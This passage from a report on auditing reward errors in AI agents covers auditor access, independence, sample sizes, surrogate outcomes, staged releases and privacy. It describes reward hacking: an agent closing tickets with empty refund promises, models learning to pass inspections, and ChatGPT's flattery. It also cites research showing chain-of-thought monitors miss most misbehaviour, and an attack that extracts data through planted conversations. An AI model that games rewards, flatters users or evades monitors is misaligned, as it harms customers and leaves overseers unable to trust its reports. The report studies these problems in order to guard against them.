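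He is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement. His doubts about METR's independence are harder to reconcile with its published findings. Earlier in 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its argument that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of automating research in dangerous ways. METR also said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Even a reviewer willing to criticise a company can miss things, though, and six people can examine only a small part of what Anthropic does.

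### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Silva (2026), in *Superintelligence Accord*, describes the accord as a one-page voluntary pledge. The companies design their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026).

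The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed to the following ones (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Companies that miss the dates face no penalties (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), although the White House has considered giving the accord legal force.

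Much less is known about what the auditors will do. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they will "monitor model safety". The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. These aims fit incidents like Claude's break-ins much better than they fit a reward that teaches flattery. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. It is unclear what data they will see, whether they can choose it, and whether the public will be able to read their findings.

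A company could apparently meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that reads only the documents the company supplies, or by giving its auditor the kind of access METR has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord when introducing METR's new role, and names the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as other evaluators. The other five companies may choose very different arrangements.

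### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the most widely used classification of auditor access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and used the system, including training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need white-box and outside-the-box access because queries alone can miss faults and rarely explain them.

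Training records are more useful for finding reward errors than access to the model's internals. An auditor with GPT-4o's weights might have found what inside the model produced the flattery, but not that OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up ratings. The three kinds of access also aren't cumulative. In the November assessment, METR saw internal records and interviewed staff but could not directly use the unreleased models.

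In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) proposed a different scale, based on how much confidence an audit can justify. Its four levels run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. The choice of cases matters under this approach, because a deceptive developer would start by controlling which cases the auditor sees.

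The table compares current arrangements by what a reviewer would need to find a reward error.

| Arrangement | Reward definitions | Scores of individual outputs | Later outcomes for users | Who picks the cases | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by queries only | No | No | No | The tester | Depends on terms of use |
| METR's October review | Only what the report contained | Only what the report contained | Only what the report contained | Anthropic | Anthropic could veto |
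| METR's November assessment | Unclear | Unclear | None described | METR asked, Anthropic could decline | Yes, with redactions |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Probably some | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, with redactions |
| Auditors under the accord | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The outcomes column has the fewest entries. Developers may not have this information, since a chatbot company rarely learns whether a user followed the chatbot's advice or what happened afterwards. In that case, reviewers with complete access to a developer's files would still need surveys of users or records from the organisations that use the model.

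### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in pollution audits in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. They later added bonuses for accuracy.

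These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Audits of AI systems are also harder to check, because two experts may disagree about whether a reward is sound, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney. Repeating part of the work would still help. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

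METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments and is funded by donations, which avoids the simplest conflict of interest. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the November work, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic also says evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. But it still chose its reviewer, and could choose another next year. An independent body that assigned auditors and paid them from a levy on developers would remove that power, though it would first have to find enough people who understand AI training and don't have friends at the companies.

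### Legal protection for outside testers

Researchers without an invitation can still test a released chatbot, but doing so may break its terms of use. Someone who checks whether a chatbot encourages delusions, for example, has to send the kind of message that a company's misuse filters look for. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of losing their accounts or being sued discourages researchers from this work. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith and follow rules on disclosure.

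Companies can reasonably object that anyone trying to misuse a model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested having trusted outside organisations vet researchers in advance, or letting suspended researchers appeal to an independent reviewer. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, added a standard form for reporting flaws and a central system for passing reports to every developer whose models might have the same flaws. The central system suits reward errors well, since several companies train on user ratings and could make the same mistake.

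Outside testers who were promised protection could document flattery sooner and on a larger scale, and publish what they found, but they still wouldn't see the rewards that led to it. Facebook's points for comments and emoji became public because an employee took internal documents with her, and a promise to protect outside testers would not have covered her.

### Security, privacy and competition

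Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Both are stronger reasons for withholding information from the public than from a reviewer. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). These restrictions reduce the risk of a leak, though each additional person with access adds to it.

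If AI development is already moving too fast, as the company believes, its worry about helping rivals is more than self-interest, because publishing a training method could speed up every developer. But Brinsa objects that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". A second review team, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors.

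Privacy is a more serious obstacle to collecting outcomes, because chatbot conversations can contain medical details, family quarrels and confessions. Reviewers don't always need to read the conversations. Anthropic's researchers used Claude models to count warning signs in 1.5 million conversations, and an outside team could specify such a count and receive only the totals. For studies that follow people after a conversation, users could consent to a survey. Company staff could then match the answers to the reward scores and remove the names, much as Treasury economists did for the tax researchers.

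A developer could also let reviewers score answers with its reward function without showing them how the function works. Reviewers would submit pairs of answers, one frank and one flattering but otherwise alike. If the flattering answers consistently scored higher, reviewers could publish the size of the difference without revealing the formula to rivals.

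## What it would take to find reward errors in AI agents

Even if reviewers could run a developer's reward function, they would still have to find out how the rewarded behaviour affected people. Customer service is a good place to study both the reward function and these effects, because a company's payment records often show whether customers received the money they were owed.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle customer requests, called tickets. The developer trained the agent with a reward of 1 for each ticket it closed without human help and 0 for the rest. The retailer wants its customers' problems solved, but the agent can earn the same reward by promising a refund that never arrives, or by giving such useless answers that the customer gives up.

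The retailer is invented, but companies use similar proxies. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, bills for a "resolution" when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. This is a billing rule and may play no part in Fin's training. A post on the company's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but not if they return by email or phone.

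### The audit step by step

An audit of the retailer's agent could run as follows.

1. Fix the outcomes in advance. Auditors take the goal from the retailer's refund policy and its promises to customers. Before seeing any results, they choose two outcomes: whether the customer still has the problem after 30 days, and whether a customer entitled to a refund has received it.
2. Record the reward. For each ticket, the developer notes which model handled it, which version of the reward trained that model, and what score that reward gives the finished ticket.
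3. Draw tickets by lot, whatever their score, as the US tax agency does with returns. The sample must include tickets that the agent left open or passed to staff.
4. Check the outcomes independently. Reviewers who can't see the score read the order history and decide whether the policy entitled the customer to money. Payment records show whether it arrived, and a short survey asks whether the problem is solved.
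5. Compare outcomes among tickets with the same score.
6. Test whether another reward would have favoured different behaviour.

For the fifth step, suppose the auditors look at refund requests that the agent closed, all of which earned a reward of 1.

| What the agent did | Tickets audited | Customer entitled to money but unpaid after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Settled the refund at once | 700 | 70 (10%) |
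| Said the refund would follow | 700 | 105 (15%) |

The reward is the same in both rows, so it doesn't discourage empty promises. But the gap doesn't prove that the reward encouraged them. The agent may promise a later refund mainly in harder cases, such as when the warehouse has to inspect a returned item, so auditors should compare similar requests.

They should also check whether the payment software failed. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent with such a check built in at Keeta, the Chinese company Meituan's food-delivery business. After confirming a failure, the system determines whether the model, its instructions or one of its tools was responsible. Only the model's own errors go back into training.

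The sixth step tests the reward. The developer could have the model write eight replies to each of several hundred saved tickets, then score them with both the current reward and one that requires the correct refund decision. If both rewards nearly always pick the same reply, changing the reward would probably achieve little. If they often disagree, the developer can train one copy of the model on each reward and compare the copies on new tickets. Scoring the replies to saved tickets requires simulated customers, because nobody knows how the real customers would have reacted to replies they never saw. Simulated customers may behave differently from real ones.

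Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, ran experiments of this kind at the company T-Tech, on an agent that answers questions about a referral programme. They trained versions of one model on different rewards. When they rewarded it only for including verified facts from human operators' replies, a judging model flagged 76.7% of its written answers for errors such as unsupported claims. When they rewarded it only for making claims that its own evidence supported, the figure was 24.8%, but it addressed the customer's need in only 61.8% of its responses, compared with 86.8% under the first reward.

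Another version earned extra reward for resembling the operators' standard answers. It matched them better than the final version did, but in a live trial it closed fewer conversations without human help (78.6% against 84.4%). Reviewers also found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations, compared with 0.9% for the final version. Similarity to the operators' answers was therefore a poor guide to which reward would work best with customers.

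### How many tickets an audit needs

The number of tickets depends mostly on how rare the failure is. Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates in the two groups. For a test at 5% significance with 80% power, the number of tickets per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

At 5% significance, the test gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no gap. With 80% power, it detects a gap of the stated size four times in five. The last column is based on an assumed review time of ten minutes per ticket.

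| Failure rates to tell apart | Tickets per group | Reviewing time for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | about 680 | 230 hours |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | 770 hours |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 | 7,800 hours |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | about 235,000 | 78,000 hours |

A few reviewers could do the first audit in a month, but the third would take one person about four years. These numbers include only tickets with known outcomes. If only 40% of customers answer the survey, auditors must contact 1,700 customers per group to get 680 answers, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Using payment records instead of a survey avoids this problem.

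Auditors need more data when a reward has many possible values. If they divide the scores into ten bands and test each one separately, they have to use a stricter threshold to account for the multiple tests, and so need about 1,160 tickets per group in every band, or 23,200 in all. A single test across all the bands would need far fewer tickets, but could miss a gap confined to one of them.

T-Tech's reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%). This was enough to show that the agent met the company's 5% limit. They would have needed about 3,300 segments per group to distinguish a rate of 0.7% from one of 1.4%.

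Even very large samples contain few examples of the rarest behaviour. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an automated analysis of 250,000 conversations, which estimated the rate of requests that broke the company's election rules at about 0.002%, or about five conversations in a sample of this size. With so few, the true rate could easily be a third of the estimate or twice as high.

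For rare harms, auditors can combine a targeted search with random checks of the tickets the search does not flag. Suppose an automated screen flags 10,000 of a million tickets. Reviewers check 1,000 of the flagged tickets and find serious harm in 100, which suggests about 1,000 harmful tickets among the 10,000. They also check 3,000 unflagged tickets and find no serious harm. By a standard approximation, the highest rate consistent with finding none in n cases is 3/n, or 0.1% here. The 990,000 unflagged tickets could therefore include up to 990 harmful ones, nearly as many as the screen flagged.

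One confirmed case of severe harm, such as an agent emptying a customer's account, is reason enough to examine the reward without waiting for a statistically significant gap.

### Why rewards are harder to audit than risk scores

A hospital has each patient's risk score when staff use it, but a developer uses a reward in training and may never calculate it for live tickets. So auditors need the developer to keep each old reward function and run it on live tickets afterwards. This isn't always possible, because some rewards depend on information that exists only in training, such as a known correct answer. Removing a reward also doesn't remove the habits the model learned from it, as OpenAI found when ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

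When developers combine several rewards, the total can hide differences between them. The core of T-Tech's final reward was

p × (0.3 + 0.7c),

where p is the share of an answer's claims that the agent's evidence supported, and c measures how fully the answer covered the verified facts in the operator's reply. The full formula added a bonus for looking up information and penalties for breaking rules or writing too much. If we ignore these, an answer with p = 1 and c = 0.5 scores 0.65. So does an answer with p = 0.65 and c = 1, although about a third of its claims lack support. An equal-score test could show whether customers fare equally well with both kinds of answer, but auditors need the separate parts of the score to know which answers to compare.

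Agents also influence the outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* argues that even a predictive score is an intervention, because it changes what officials decide. An agent that issues refunds makes the decision itself and may also write the record of it. If it notes "refund issued" on the ticket and the payment fails, an auditor who reads only the ticket will count a success. Keeta's simulated tests check whether the business system recorded the refund or cancellation, regardless of what the agent told the customer.

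Independent measures matter even in a careful system like Keeta's. Over five rounds of training, the share of conversations that its inspection process judged bad fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. But similar inspections had picked the failures used in training, so the model may partly have learned to pass inspections. Customer satisfaction is better evidence, and it rose from 4.6 percentage points below the old model's to 1.7 points above it.

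Finally, the developer may never see the results. A retailer knows whether it paid a refund, its payment provider knows whether the money arrived, and the developer knows the reward. Coding agents are unusual because public repositories hold many of their results in one place. Some privacy measures spread the records further. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system that stores business customers' data in cloud environments the customers control, which protects confidential information but leaves Anthropic with less data to study.

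Businesses themselves can now record more of what their agents do. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announces detailed records of agents' activity in a common format. These records could help a retailer reconstruct what an agent did, but the retailer would still need the developer's reward scores.

An audit that compares retailers using one version of an agent with retailers using another needs a larger sample, because tickets from the same retailer tend to have similar outcomes. If auditors take 20 tickets from each retailer and outcomes within a retailer have a correlation of 0.05, they need 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many tickets, or about 1,330 per group instead of 680.

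### Predicting outcomes that arrive late

Some outcomes take years to appear, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Economists and medical researchers often use a surrogate, an early outcome that predicts a later one. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction of the later outcome.

Their method uses two datasets. An older one contains both early outcomes S and the late outcome Y, along with background facts X about each person. From this, researchers calculate the surrogate index, which is the average late outcome for people with given early outcomes and background:

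μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The second dataset comes from an experiment in which only early outcomes are available so far. If the experiment assigns people at random, the estimated effect of a new reward is

E[μ(S, X) | new reward] − E[μ(S, X) | old reward].

Suppose the retailer wants to predict after 48 hours how many problems will be solved within 30 days. In past data, 90% of customers who didn't return within 48 hours had their problem solved, compared with 40% of those who did. With the old reward, 30% of customers return, so the index, or predicted share of problems solved, is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 75%. With the new reward, only 20% return, and the index rises to 80%.

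This prediction relies on the surrogacy assumption that the new reward affects the final outcome only through the early outcomes. The assumption fails if the new agent keeps customers from returning by telling them to allow ten working days for a refund. If only 75% of the customers who don't return get their problem solved, the true share of problems solved is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 68%, a loss of seven percentage points instead of the gain of five that the index predicts.

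In Athey and colleagues' example of online advertisements, clicks may predict purchases when the advertisements are informative, but not when they are clickbait. Adding other early measures, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the error. The retailer could likewise add whether a payment had left its account within 48 hours.

The method also assumes that early outcomes predict late ones equally well in both datasets, which may be false if the old data came from human staff. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains another problem, hidden causes. For example, well-organised customers may contact the retailer less often and solve more problems themselves. The index would then exaggerate the benefit of reducing repeat contact.

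The method can work well when its assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. Using only the first six quarters of data, their estimates were close to the long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the full nine years. But the programme's staff weren't trying to raise the index. If a developer put the index into the reward, reinforcement learning would train the agent to raise it, and the agent could exploit any weakness in the link between early and late outcomes.

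Evidence from online platforms is fairly reassuring about ordinary product changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that long-term effects seldom have the opposite sign to short-term ones. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time.

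The exceptions matter for rewards, however, because they include changes to content quality. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. By most measures, these users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Participants also described how gaming a measure can break its link with later results. If activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, a team could raise the first by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

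These comparisons are mostly between early and late versions of the same business measure, such as daily use, so they provide little evidence about whether closing a ticket predicts that the problem is solved. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute" for a well-run long-term experiment.

### Releasing a new reward in stages

A staged release can provide such an experiment. The retailer would give a random 5% of its customers an agent trained on the new reward and keep a comparison group of equal size on the old one. It should assign customers rather than tickets, because a customer whose problem one agent doesn't solve may return and get the other agent. The two agents should differ only in their reward, or the retailer can't tell what caused a difference in outcomes. Before the release begins, the retailer should also decide how large a rise in unpaid refunds would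 lead it to stop the release.

T-Tech used two randomised trials. The first compared five systems among 19,118 customers over nine days. The second compared the chosen agent with the company's older scripted bot over eight days, using about 17,500 conversations for each.

| | Scripted bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers making contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
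| Reviewed interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

Stoianov and colleagues tracked repeat contact because closing a conversation "does not necessarily mean resolution". If the agent had closed more conversations by giving bad answers, errors and repeat contact would probably have risen, but both fell. These results are good evidence that the agent improved on the bot. They don't rule out that some customers gave up for good, since those customers wouldn't make contact again within 48 hours. A follow-up after 30 days could find them.

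Rare failures make staged releases slow. If the retailer handles 10,000 tickets a day and gives 5% of them to the new agent, it takes 47 days to collect the 23,500 tickets needed to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. The retailer then has to wait another 30 days for the last outcomes. A longer comparison also keeps half the people in it on the worse agent for longer. Developers may keep updating the new agent during the test, in which case the result reflects a series of changes instead of one reward.

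### Protecting privacy

Auditors could link reward scores to customers' purchases, payments and complaints inside a secure research environment, like those that EU regulators can require for platform data. For each ticket, the developer and the retailer would replace the ticket number with the same unique code, which the system would use to match their records. Auditors could analyse the matched records there but export only totals that someone had checked for private details.

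Another approach is to have an AI model summarise conversations so that researchers never read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool of the same name, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. A model records chosen features of each conversation, such as its topic, while leaving out private details. The tool groups similar conversations, discards groups with too few people, and describes the rest. A model then checks the descriptions for private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, the tool put 94% in the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

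In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers chose their own questions and saw only totals and descriptions. Such a tool could easily count how often the retailer's agent promises a later refund, which would help auditors decide what to compare.

It could not show whether the refund arrived, because that information is outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists further limits. The pilot excluded business customers, and each study drew a separate sample, so researchers could not follow users over time. Results will also exaggerate harm if a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, because it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Researchers can't easily catch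 such mistakes without reading the conversations.

The privacy protection has limits too. Testers from Imperial College London could not identify any user from the pilot's published results. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an attacker who planted conversations could extract medical details from up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its real system. A secure environment with vetted researchers offers stronger protection and can also include payment records.

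### Why reasoning records can't replace outcomes

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can have a second model, called a monitor, read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If the reasoning reliably revealed what a model had learned to pursue, auditors could find reward errors without waiting 30 days for outcome data.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this with three models and three tasks. For each task they wrote a correct reward and a wrong one:

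- Length. The prompt set a word limit, but the wrong reward paid for exceeding it.
- Judging. The model compared two answers that people had liked equally, and the wrong reward paid for preferring the one from Google's Gemini.
- Coding. The prompt asked for a correct program, but the wrong reward paid for passing some of the tests and failing others.

One copy of each model was trained on the correct reward and another on the wrong one. On average, the copies trained on the wrong reward showed the unwanted behaviour in 87% of their outputs, compared with 5% for those trained on the correct reward. Yet the monitor flagged only 18% of the bad outputs. In the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. A more capable monitor did somewhat better on the length and coding tasks, but caught no more cases of bias towards Gemini, which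 the models' reasoning rarely mentioned.

Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model reasons mainly about what its prompt asks for, while training pushes its output towards whatever earns the reward, so the two can differ without the model hiding anything. The retailer's agent might likewise write that it should help the customer get a refund, and then close the ticket with an empty promise. Suspicious reasoning is still worth investigating, but its absence is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

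The wrong rewards in these experiments were simple, and each directly contradicted the prompt. Real errors are often subtler. Removing the word limit from the prompt, so that nothing contradicted the reward, made the reasoning even less informative for two of the three models.

The researchers also found a partial remedy. They gave another language model a selection of outputs with their scores and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. For the judging task, this model wrote that the reward favoured Gemini's response "regardless of response quality". The researchers then trained new copies of the original models to mention this description in their reasoning. The monitor now flagged 85% of the bad outputs, though it also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models. The models still misbehaved in 79% of their outputs, because the reward was still wrong.

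Auditors could use the first part of this method by itself. They would need only outputs and their scores, not a prior suspicion about what is wrong. For the retailer, the method might produce the description "favours replies that end the conversation quickly". Auditors would then need the payment records and the survey to find out whether quick endings leave customers without their money.

### Who holds the data

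An outsider could approach the retailer first, as Obermeyer's team did with a hospital. Retailers could make this easier if their purchase contracts required developers to score a random sample of tickets with the reward used to train the agent.

| Data | Who holds it | What an outside auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Reward definition and version history | Developer | The developer's agreement; the EU's AI Office can request some documentation |
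| Score of each output, with its separate parts | Developer, if it kept the reward function | The developer's agreement, since outsiders have no clear legal right |
| Copies of the model trained on other rewards | Nobody until the developer trains them | The developer's agreement to run the experiment |
| Agent's actions, such as attempted refunds | The business using the agent, and sometimes the developer | The agreement of whoever holds them |
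| Conversations | Developer for most consumer chatbots; the business for many company accounts | Users' consent, or the holder's agreement with privacy safeguards |
| Refunds and payments | The business and its payment provider | The business's agreement, or customers' consent to share their own statements |
| Repeat contact by phone or email | The business | The business's agreement |
| Whether the problem remains after 30 days | The customer | The customer's consent to a survey |
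| Later changes to an agent's code | Public repositories, or the company for private code | Nothing for public code; the company's permission for private code |
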